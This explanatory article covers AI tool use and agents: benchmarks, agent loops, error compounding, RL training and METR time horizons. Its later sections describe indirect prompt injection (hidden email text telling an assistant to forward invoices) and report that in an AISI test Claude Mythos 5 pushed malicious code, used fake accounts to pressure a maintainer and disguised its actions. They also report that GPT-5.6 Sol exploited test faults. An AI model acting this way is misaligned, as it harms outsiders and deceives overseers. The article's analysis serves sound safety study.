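Benchmarks have moved from single tool calls to whole tasks on real servers. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) has 1,000 tasks, each with a list of facts that the final answer must contain, so a model may find them in any way. Scale AI, which runs the public leaderboard, says that models have to find the right tools in a cluttered list, fill in the arguments, recover from errors and combine the results. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest in the paper, with 62.3%. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 7.2%, according to AI Paper Delta's automated summary of the paper.

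*The Tool Decathlon* (Li et al.) has longer tasks, which involve several applications and take about 20 turns on average. A program checks each outcome. The best model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6% of the 108 tasks, and the best openly available model completed 20.1%.

Both leading models date from 2025, and Anthropic has released several stronger ones since, so these scores are probably a minimum for what models can do now. More recent results vary with the type of task. Lambert reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 2026 model, scored 92.9% on the telephone-company part of τ-bench, the customer service test that Anthropic used to evaluate its "think" tool. But Claude Opus 4.8, using purpose-built tools, fully completed only a minority of the office tasks set by Mak and colleagues.

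Small error rates add up over a task with many calls, although agents can notice and repair some mistakes. τ-bench measures reliability on whole tasks by how often a model succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. A model that completes a task 80% of the time will complete it eight times in a row only 17% of the time, which matters to a company with thousands of customers.

Scores also depend on the harness. Lambert cites an NVIDIA experiment in which one model solved 34.6% of SWE-bench Verified in a familiar harness and 3.8% in an unfamiliar one. After reinforcement learning in the unfamiliar harness, it solved 26.4%. Developers of open models now train them in several harnesses for this reason. Scale AI had to re-score every model on its leaderboard after it standardized its harness.

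### Typical errors

A harness can detect some wrong calls from their form alone. The weather function makes the difference clear:

| Error | Example | Does validation catch it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented tool | The model calls `get_weather_report`, which nobody declared | Yes |
| Invalid argument | The unit is "kelvin" | Yes |
| Wrong tool | The user asks about today, and the model calls a function for next week's forecast | No |
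| Invented value | The user names no city, and the model writes "New York" | No |
| No suitable tool | The user asks about the weather on a day in 1950, and the model calls `get_current_weather` | No |
| Missing call | The model makes up the weather without calling anything | No |

Declarations and constrained decoding have largely dealt with the first two errors, which were very common in the Gorilla experiments. But constrained decoding may make invented values more likely. If the schema requires a location and the user gave none, a model that has begun a call can't omit the field, so it has to write something.

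In *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025) tested what models do when a request lacks necessary information or a tool they need is unavailable. Their benchmark, FAIL-TALMS, uses 906 working tools and has 1,749 examples. In 575 of them, the model can fulfil the request, such as "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?" The researchers made another 599 by removing necessary information from these requests, leaving, for example, "What is the weather?" For the other 575, they kept the request but took away a tool it needed.

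The researchers also asked each model directly whether it had enough information or the right tools. In the table, "noticed" is the percentage of cases in which the model answered "no" or "I don't know", and "solved" is the percentage in which GPT-4o judged the final response successful.

| Model | Nothing missing: solved | Information missing: solved | Information missing: noticed | Tool missing: solved | Tool missing: noticed |
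| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67 | 31 | 42 | 25 | 70 |
| GPT-4o | 68 | 36 | 18 | 28 | 6 |
| Qwen 72B | 54 | 40 | 8 | 15 | 3 |
| Llama 405B | 53 | 25 | 11 | 24 | 2 |
| Llama 70B | 31 | 29 | 19 | 7 | 36 |

Most of these models nearly always answered that they had the right tools when they didn't. Claude was much better at detecting when it lacked the right tools, but it solved slightly fewer of the affected tasks than GPT-4o. Larger models weren't reliably better at detecting the problem, since the largest Llama model did so less often than the medium-sized one.

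Some of the successes with missing information were reasonable guesses. If a user asked how "the stock" was doing today, a model might report the S&P 500, the most widely followed American index, and the grader accepted that. But guessing also leads to errors. In one example from the paper, a user asks for a translation of their name without giving it, and the model translates the words "my name".

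Letting the models ask a person questions helped a lot when information was missing. Claude's success rate rose from 31% to 61%, GPT-4o's from 36% to 61%, and Llama 405B's from 25% to 53%. Asking made almost no difference when a tool was missing, partly because a person can't easily do the work of a tool such as a rocket simulator. Models that noticed a problem also didn't reliably ask for help. When a person couldn't replace the missing tool, Claude noticed the problem in 85% of cases but asked for help in only 27%.

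These models all date from 2024 and are well behind current ones. In the newer MCP-Atlas results, which cover models up to Claude Opus 4.5, tool-use mistakes were still the largest group of failures. AI Paper Delta puts their share at 56.7% and lists making no call as the most common single cause. Failing to make a call is the opposite of the error that FAIL-TALMS tests for. Training against one can encourage the other, as Luo and colleagues found when they trained a model only on correct attempts that contained a call.

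## What makes a tool-using model an agent

An agent is a system in which a language model repeatedly chooses the next action until it signals that the task is done or the surrounding software stops it. A program that connects a model to even fifty tools is not an agent if a programmer decided in advance when each tool runs.

Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic made this distinction in their December 2024 essay *Building effective agents*. They call the fixed arrangement a "workflow", in which code written in advance determines when the model and the tools run. In an agent, the models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage".

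### The loop

Suppose a shop wants to answer customers who write about late parcels. A workflow for this could be three lines long:

```
order = find_order(email)
parcel = track_parcel(order)
return model("Write a reply.", email, order, parcel)
```

The model runs once, at the end, so nothing it writes can change the earlier steps. If a customer mistypes the order number, the first line fails, and the program can recover only if the programmer foresaw the mistake.

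An agent for the same job could look like this:

```
context = [instructions, tool_descriptions, email]
for step in range(100):
    output = model(context)
    context.append(output)
    if output.tool_call is None:
        return output
    context.append(run(output.tool_call))
return "Stopped after 100 steps"
```

This code contains nothing specific to orders or parcels. The model might look up the order, get an error, search for the customer by name instead, find two orders and track both. The programmer still chooses the tools and the limit of 100 steps, but the sequence of steps depends on what the model writes.

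An agent's flexibility makes it harder to predict than a workflow. An engineer can read every possible path of a workflow from its code and easily predict the cost of each run. According to *Agentic Workflows*, Anthropic recommends starting with the simplest workflow that fits and using an agent only when nobody can list the task's branches beforehand.

Others define agents differently. Willison, in a note on *Building effective agents*, complained that most people who use the word "agent" assume everyone shares their definition. His own is "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (an LLM is a large language model). Consider a script that asks a model to repair a program, runs the tests, passes any errors back to the model and repeats until the tests succeed. It has tools, a loop and a goal, so it is arguably an agent by Willison's definition. Under Anthropic's definition it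 is a workflow, because the script always alternates between the same two steps. Hugging Face's *Workflow vs. Agent* agrees with Anthropic that the distinction depends on whether a script or the model directs the system while it runs, and says that a workflow can contain loops.

Definitions from before language models are much broader. Franklin and Graesser (1997) counted as an agent any system that senses its environment and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, even a thermostat. Anthropic's definition is narrower but more useful in practice, because it separates systems whose steps an engineer can know in advance from those that must be run to find out.

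### Five cases

| System | What determines the next step | What ends the run | Agent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pipeline that always runs five searches | The program | The program, after the fifth search | No |
| Toolformer | The model may make one call | The end of the text | No |
| LaMDA | The first word of the model's output | A reply to the user, or the limit of four queries | Barely |
| WebGPT | The model's command | An `End` command, or the limit of 100 actions | Yes, while browsing |
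| Coding agent that runs for hours | The model's command | The model's last message, or a limit on time or cost | Yes |

Toolformer can decide to call a tool, but it can't use the result to make a second call, so there is no loop. LaMDA meets the definition because after each search result the model decides whether to search again or reply. Few people would call it an agent, though, since those were its only two options, and in the conversation about Rosalie Gascoigne it sent the same query twice. It still qualifies because the definition covers only who controls the steps, not how well they go.

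WebGPT is an agent inside a small workflow, because the harness always follows the browsing with a separate phase in which the model writes the answer. Workflows inside agents are also common. Hugging Face recommends scripting the routines that must be predictable and letting an agent call them as single steps. For instance, the shop's agent could hand every refund to a fixed routine that checks the amount.

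By this test, the coding agent differs from WebGPT only in degree. It can run any command the computer accepts, and it may take hundreds of steps. Developers still needed several years to get from WebGPT to coding agents.

### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The user gave the program a role and a few goals. At each step, GPT-4 had to respond in a fixed format with its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of that plan and one command, such as searching the web or writing a file. The harness ran the command, added the result to the context and prompted GPT-4 for the next step. This was ReAct's loop with a plan and a criticism added. Users could approve every command or let the program run unattended.

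BabyAGI, which the investor Yohei Nakajima published at about the same time, kept a list of tasks and repeated four steps:

1. Take the first task off the list and have the model carry it out, with the results of related earlier tasks in its context.
2. Store the result.
3. Have the model write new tasks, based on the objective and the latest result.
4. Have the model put the list in order of priority.

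BabyAGI was partly a workflow, because the program fixed this cycle, and partly an agent, because the model determined which tasks were on the list. Its first version had no outside tools, so if a task was to phone three suppliers, the model could only write about phoning them.

Many people hoped they could now hand over whole projects. Auto-GPT's suggested role for new users was an AI that develops and runs businesses to increase their net worth. Within weeks it was one of the most popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and people were using it to work on software, market research and articles.

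The programs repeated searches they had already made, split tasks into ever smaller ones and seldom finished anything long. One reason was that GPT-4's standard context held only about 8,000 tokens, so the harness had to drop or condense earlier steps, and the model then repeated them. Another was that usually only the model checked its work, and it had no new evidence when it criticized its own plan. Failure was also expensive. At 3 cents per thousand input tokens, a step with a full context cost 24 cents, so 50 such steps cost $12 whether or not the task succeeded.

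GPT-4 itself was probably the main obstacle. OpenAI had trained it to answer messages well, which is different from finishing a task of 50 steps. The loop was not at fault, since mini-SWE-agent later solved most of its software problems with a harness of about 100 lines. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, ran into the same limit, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*. It bet from the start on agents that run for hours, but for its first year the models weren't good enough. Cognition now considers the idea workable with Claude Fable 5, though Anthropic sells that model and so has an interest in reporting this.

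### How errors add up

Small error rates add up over the steps of a task, as they do in long multiplication. This helps explain why programs like Auto-GPT did well at single steps and badly at long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the task, then

P(success over n steps) = pⁿ

| Reliability per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | Longest task with at least even odds |
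| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 692 steps |

A small increase in the success rate per step, from 95% to 99%, makes the longest feasible task about five times as long. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes it about ten times as long.

An agent that gets feedback can correct some of its errors, but the formula treats every error as fatal. A coding agent that misspells a variable sees an error message and corrects the spelling. If 5% of steps go wrong but the agent repairs four fifths of those errors, only 1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and the chance of completing 20 steps is 82% instead of 36%.

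It also assumes that errors are independent, and they often aren't. One bad step can cause others, as when ReAct repeated a useless search because its context already contained the same search twice. Some tasks are also beyond a model, while others are easy for it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives an example. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a coin toss, GPT-5 would have succeeded in six out of six attempts on only 1.6% of the tasks. Errors within each attempt could still be independent, since the tasks may differ in difficulty, but the results mean that a single reliability figure per step predicts little about a particular task.

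### Reinforcement learning on whole trajectories

Imitation is a poor way to teach a model to repair its mistakes, because demonstrations mostly contain correct steps. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own trajectories, mistakes included. If it runs a wrong command, reads the error message, fixes the command and completes the task, the reward applies to the whole trajectory, so training also makes the repair more likely.

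OpenAI trained deep research this way, and with o3, in April 2025, it brought the method to a general model that could search the web and run Python in the middle of its reasoning. OpenAI hasn't published the details of o3's training. Researchers elsewhere have documented similar methods openly, among them *Search-R1* (2025), which trains a model to use a search engine:

1. **Environment.** The model gets a question and can search a collection of Wikipedia passages. Each query returns the three passages that fit best.
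2. **Trajectory.** The model writes its reasoning, queries and answer between fixed markers. When it finishes a query, the harness runs the search, inserts the passages and lets the model continue, until it answers or reaches a limit.
3. **Reward.** A program compares the final answer with the reference. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. The model gets nothing for searching or for sensible reasoning.
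4. **Update.** Training makes the tokens of better-than-expected trajectories more probable and those of worse ones less probable.
5. **Masking.** As in TALM, the update skips every token that came from the search engine.

Masking takes one extra factor in the policy gradient from the section on TALM:

Σ m × A × ∇ log p(token)

Here A is the advantage, as before, and m is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for tokens from a tool. For a question that takes two searches, such as where the architect of the Sydney Opera House was born, a trajectory might look like this:

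| Segment | Written by | m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I need to know who designed the Sydney Opera House." | Model | 1 |
| Query: Sydney Opera House architect | Model | 1 |
| Three passages, one of which names Jørn Utzon | Search engine | 0 |
| "Now I need his birthplace." | Model | 1 |
| Query: Jørn Utzon born | Model | 1 |
| Three passages, one of which mentions Copenhagen | Search engine | 0 |
| Answer: Copenhagen | Model | 1 |

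If each passage has 100 words, 600 words came from the search engine and about 30 from the model. Without the mask, a correct answer would mostly train the model to write encyclopedia passages. The masked text stays in the context, so the model still learns to use it.

*Search-R1* tested this on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights and found that training with the mask was more stable and gave larger improvements. *R1-Searcher* (2025) also masks retrieved documents, and *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same reason for masking, which is that the model didn't produce those tokens, so they don't reflect its decisions. The mistake is still easy to make, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, warns of a masking bug that silently ruined a fine-tuning run.

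For a coding agent, the environment can be a copy of a software project with a command line, and the reward can depend on whether hidden tests pass. The method works best on tasks where a program can check the outcome, which helps explain why agents have improved most on such tasks.

### Measuring the length of tasks

METR measures agents by how long their tasks take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed experts on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI agents. For each agent they fitted a curve of this form:

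P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

The variable t is the time a human expert needs for the task, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h that probability is one half, so h is the agent's "50% time horizon". A hypothetical agent with a two-hour horizon and β = 0.8 would succeed on about 25% of eight-hour tasks and 80% of 21-minute tasks.

The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, and agents usually finish them several times faster than people do. The people in the comparison are skilled, with about five years of experience on average, but they don't know the project, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who knew the code would often need less time.

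In the 2025 paper, o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The paper attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Growth then sped up. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the recent pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, though METR (2026) still found a doubling time of about seven months over the whole period since 2019.

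By May 2026, models were becoming too capable for the test. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and used much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. Going from o3's 110 minutes to 40 hours takes about four and a half doublings. GPT-6 Astra came out 17 months after o3, which makes one doubling every 3.8 months, close to Faisal's figure.

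### Disputes about the measure

Statisticians have questioned what a doubling means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for them than two-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

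The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for this uncertainty always changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore better established than any single horizon figure, including the working week.

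Cheating makes the newest results harder to interpret. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these cheating attempts.

The most serious objection is that METR's original tasks are tidier than real work, because they are self-contained and a program can score them. The November update therefore added tasks that require judgment, and the models did much worse on those. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked the models to design new tests for AI systems and considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people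 at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard for an employee.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated the gap by comparing METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. At 80% reliability, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam extrapolated the benchmark horizons from a general index of AI capability, and some of the companies' real tasks may have been impossible. Even if he is off by a factor of three, a model with a one-week horizon on METR's tasks would manage only far shorter tasks in an ordinary office.

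### A team of agents

In August 2026, dozens of agents working together completed one of the longest tasks so far. The task was to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved it in the 1990s, but nobody had written a complete proof that a computer could check.

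According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the run began on 7 August and took about eleven days, and the agents wrote about six billion tokens using an internal research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. The result has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs.

The agents coordinated through Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia University's DAPLab research group helped build (DAPLab, 2026). It stores the project as a tree of mathematical statements. One agent can prove a theorem by assuming that three smaller ones are true, while other agents work on those three. Each statement has a description in ordinary language, so agents can find and reuse what others have proved. No agent has to keep the whole project in its context, so limited memory, which was one of Auto-GPT's problems, matters less.

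The proof required 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each had carried an independent 0.01% risk of an undetected error, the whole proof would have had only about a 5% chance of being correct. Lean removes nearly all of that risk, because it rejects a faulty proof and the agent can try again. The agents used about 200,000 tokens per theorem, which evidently left room for many failed attempts. A separate program confirmed that the theorem they proved was the one stated in Mathlib.

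Few tasks offer such favourable conditions. A human proof already existed, the work could be split into thousands of pieces, and a program could check each one. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports the reaction of a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same work. He thinks the result is very informative about what computer-checked proofs can now achieve, but not about mathematics itself.

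## Tool calls that change the world outside

Tool calls can have side effects, which are changes to the world outside the model, such as a sent message or an edited file. An agent that sends messages or pays bills often gets only one try, unlike the agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem, which could try again after every mistake.

### Reading a calendar, sending an email

Suppose Marta asks an assistant to tell Daniel, a client, when she can meet him next week. The model first calls a calendar tool, which returns her appointments. If the model requests the wrong week, it gets useless text in its context. It can notice that the dates are wrong and call the tool again, and neither call changes the calendar.

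The model then calls an email tool. This time it picks the wrong Daniel from the address book and sends a competitor a message that mentions the price Marta has in mind. No further tool call can undo the disclosure, and even if Marta writes to apologize, the competitor will still know the price. The calendar mistake could also have done lasting damage if the model had missed it and offered the right Daniel a meeting time when Marta would be on a plane.

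Some writing calls are easier to reverse than others. Marta can delete a draft, and a programmer can restore an earlier version of a file if the project keeps one. A payment may be returned if the recipient agrees.

Several of the methods described so far rely on repeating calls freely. TALM made up to 600 attempts at each training question, and with an email tool that could have meant 600 emails. The backtracking that Qin and colleagues added to ToolLLaMA returns the model to an earlier point in its attempt, but it resets only the context and can't unsend an email from the abandoned attempt. Even an ordinary retry can send a message twice if the mail server delivers the first one but its confirmation gets lost, because the call then looks like a failure.

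### Searches that give something away

A search query sends text to the company that runs the search engine, so it isn't purely a reading call, even though it changes nothing that the user would notice. If a law firm's assistant searches for the debts of a food company that a client secretly plans to buy, the search company could learn of the plan before the shareholders do.

Opening a web page has the same effect, because the website's server receives the address, and a model can write almost anything into it. Opening an address can also immediately trigger an action, such as cancelling a subscription.

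Whether a call changes something and whether it discloses something are therefore separate questions:

| Call | Changes something outside? | Discloses something? | Can the user undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calculator on the same computer | No | No | Nothing to undo |
| Reading the user's own calendar | No | No | Nothing to undo |
| Search query | Hardly | Yes, to the search company | No |
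| Opening an address that the model wrote | Sometimes | Yes, to the website's owner | Rarely |
| Saving an email draft | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sending an email | Yes | Yes | No |

A search query, like an email and unlike a calendar lookup, sends out text that nobody can take back. Most queries reveal little, so the distinction between reading and writing is still a useful first guide to which calls need checking. But a harness that allows every reading call without a check will also allow queries that contain secrets.

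### What the early researchers foresaw

The distinction between reading and modifying state appears in some of the first papers on tool use. Parisi and colleagues wrote in 2022 that many useful tasks need interfaces that "read or modify state", and gave the weather and a person's calendar as examples of live or private data to read. The tools they tested, a search index and a program that evaluates formulas, could not modify state, so their results cover only the safer kind of interface.

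Yao and colleagues warned in the ReAct paper's ethics statement that a model connected to the web or a physical environment might look up private information or take harmful actions. They limited the risk by choosing environments where neither was possible. Their model could read Wikipedia but not edit it. Its purchases in WebShop were simulated, so no money was lost when it bought the wrong product, as it did in most cases.

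Nakano and colleagues thought the problem through furthest, in a short passage on the risks of giving WebGPT live web access. They wrote that if the model could fill in forms, it could edit Wikipedia "to construct a reliable-looking reference". They expected reinforcement learning to reward this if the model happened to try it, even if no human demonstrator had.

Their prediction follows from how they trained WebGPT. The reward model scored answers together with their references, but didn't measure effects on Wikipedia. If the model planted a quote there and cited it, the quote would look as good as a genuine one, so the answer would score well. Training would then reinforce the edit along with the other steps that led to the answer.

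Nakano and colleagues considered the risk from WebGPT very low because its browser could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links. WebGPT was far from capable of gaining more access than it was given, but they noted that a sufficiently capable system might find a way to do so, citing Max Harms's science-fiction novel *Crystal Society*. They argued that the burden of proving web access safe should grow with a model's capabilities, "even at train time".

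The last phrase matters because a model in training tries many things by chance, and any side effects are real even if the developer never releases the model. Nakano and colleagues also suggested tripwire tests to catch a model early if it exploits its environment. For example, a developer could leave an editable reference page within the model's reach and stop the training run if the model changes it.

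### Prompt injection

An agent can also do harm by following instructions that a stranger planted in text it reads, as if its user had written them. This is called prompt injection. Suppose Marta's assistant is summarizing her new mail, and one message contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward her latest invoices to an outside address. The email tool returns the instruction with the rest of the message. If the model follows it, it writes a call to send the invoices, and the harness runs the call because its form is valid.

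Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, called this "indirect" prompt injection because the attacker leaves text where the model is likely to find it instead of writing to the model directly. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, using instructions hidden in a web page the user had open, and on test applications built with GPT-4. In one of these applications, an infected email could make an email assistant send copies of the message to the user's contacts, spreading it like a computer worm.

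Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. A program that looks up a customer in a database can send the command and the customer's name separately, so the database never runs the name as a command, whatever it contains. A language model can't separate them this way, because it receives the user's request, the developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens. Markers show which part came from a tool, and developers train models not to obey instructions found there, but this training only reduces the chance that a model will obey them.

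A filter that removed all instructions from tool results would also make agents much less useful. People often want a model to follow instructions it finds, for example when a programmer asks a coding agent to install a program by following the project's manual. The model has to work out which instructions the user would want it to follow, and an attacker can write text that makes this hard.

Developers report how often such attacks succeed in system cards, the documents in which they describe their tests of a new model. A success rate means little without the number of tries. If an attack works 1% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 emails succeeds at least once with probability

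1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Even at 0.1% per attempt, the figure is about 10%. The damage depends on the assistant's tools. Without tools, a hijacked model can only mislead the person reading its answer. Even a search tool lets it leak data by putting private details into a query or a web address.

### The July 2026 incident

Less than five years after the WebGPT paper, an agent did something close to what Nakano and colleagues had imagined, but with a public software project instead of Wikipedia. It happened during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. The task, described in AISI's *Incident Report*, was to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. Seven models made 122 attempts in all.

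In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organizations. Two came from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 came from nine of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project, software that anyone can read and propose changes to. It created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who approves changes, into accepting the code. When someone questioned the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also tried prompt injection against other people's coding assistants. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic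 Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm. It added that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being careful. AISI's security team noticed the activity only because of unusual data transfers out of a test system, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

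AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download software, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Nobody had told the agents not to involve outsiders. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within its limits, although agents in other runs misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. Because these conditions were unusual, the rate of nine runs out of 43 doesn't show how often the model would do this in ordinary use. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets.

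In both the 2021 warning and the AISI test, a model tampers with something public that volunteers maintain, because doing so would help it complete its task. WebGPT couldn't have done this because its browser had no forms to fill in, but the agents in the AISI test could create accounts and send messages. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. A burden of proof that rises with capability was supposed to prevent this mistake.

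### Whether the model took its targets for real people

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as though they were part of the simulation. If this was a real mistake, clearer information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the written summary of the model's progress from just before it submitted the code, and added facts suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation that couldn't reach the internet.

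With about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. But it still attacked in every run, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An explicit ban therefore prevented far more attacks than evidence did, but not all of them. An operator would normally put such a ban in the prompt, where it might carry more weight than in a summary.

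The model's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were often poor. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found favoured a simulated maintainer, the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training which favours completing tasks causes it. That would fit what Nakano and colleagues predicted about reinforcement learning, but the evidence is indirect because AISI doesn't know how Anthropic trained the model.

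To find out whether other models behave this way, the researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and its main stated reason when it held back:

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
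| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might have attacked if that had been easier, while Opus 5.5 mostly ruled the attack out as wrong or outside its task.

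Even that is hard to interpret, because the newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. GPT-6 Astra presents the opposite problem. In 89% of its runs it correctly wrote that its tool results were made up, so it might act differently on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that its attacks still went beyond its assigned task.

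### Safeguards and what they cost

A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a separate virtual computer, that limits what an agent's actions can affect. It suits a coding agent well, because the agent can write and test a program inside it. It is less useful for Marta's assistant, whose emails have to leave the sandbox to reach anyone. In the AISI test, the sandbox kept the agents away from the institute's other systems, and none of them tried to break out. But it couldn't protect people on the internet, because AISI had left the agents' internet access open.

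Sandboxes also fail because of simple mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four cases. A wider search of 481 million found no others as severe.

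Permissions limit which tools an agent may call and with what inputs. Marta could let her assistant read her calendar and save drafts but not send anything, or let it write only to people she has written to before. Someone has to set these limits in advance, and tight limits take away the flexibility that makes an agent worth using. If the assistant also has a general tool such as a command line, restricting the email tool won't stop it from sending messages, because it can write a short program to send them.

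Human approval is the most flexible safeguard, since a person can judge a case that no rule covers, but it requires attention. If an agent makes 300 calls in a day and each takes 20 seconds to check, the user spends 100 minutes approving them and will probably soon approve without reading. It makes more sense for the agent to ask only before calls that are hard to reverse. Developers can also make more calls reversible, for example by holding every outgoing email for ten minutes.

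In the July incident, the requirement for human approval stopped the malicious code, but the agent tried to undermine it by using fake accounts to make the reviewer less careful. An approval step is therefore weaker than it looks if the agent can influence what the reviewer sees.

In monitoring, a second program or a person watches the agent's actions and can stop it. The AISI test had no monitoring designed for this purpose. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, sees this as the failure shared by the year's incidents at several organizations. "You just don't test without monitoring," he says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organization Apollo Research, calls the experiment reasonable practice but agrees that monitoring should have been running from the start.

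An agent's written reasoning can mislead monitors that rely on it. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a separate incident, which also involved Mythos 5. Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A monitor that checks only the tool calls avoids this problem but has less information about their purpose.

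AISI has since decided to restrict network access in its cyber tests, monitor them as they run, and check that each task can be solved by the intended route. It had left the internet open because restricting access makes the tests less like a real attack. But AISI (2026) holds in its October account that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

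## Is tool use a change in kind?

A calculator and a command line are both tools, but only one of them can wipe a server. Even so, some people argue that tools in general turn a language model into something different in kind. Their argument has four steps:

1. Without tools, a model affects the world only through people who act on its text.
2. Tools give it facts and computations that no fixed weights can hold.
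3. The results of its actions let it correct its mistakes, so it can finish long tasks.
4. Together, these differences make a model with tools different in kind from one without.

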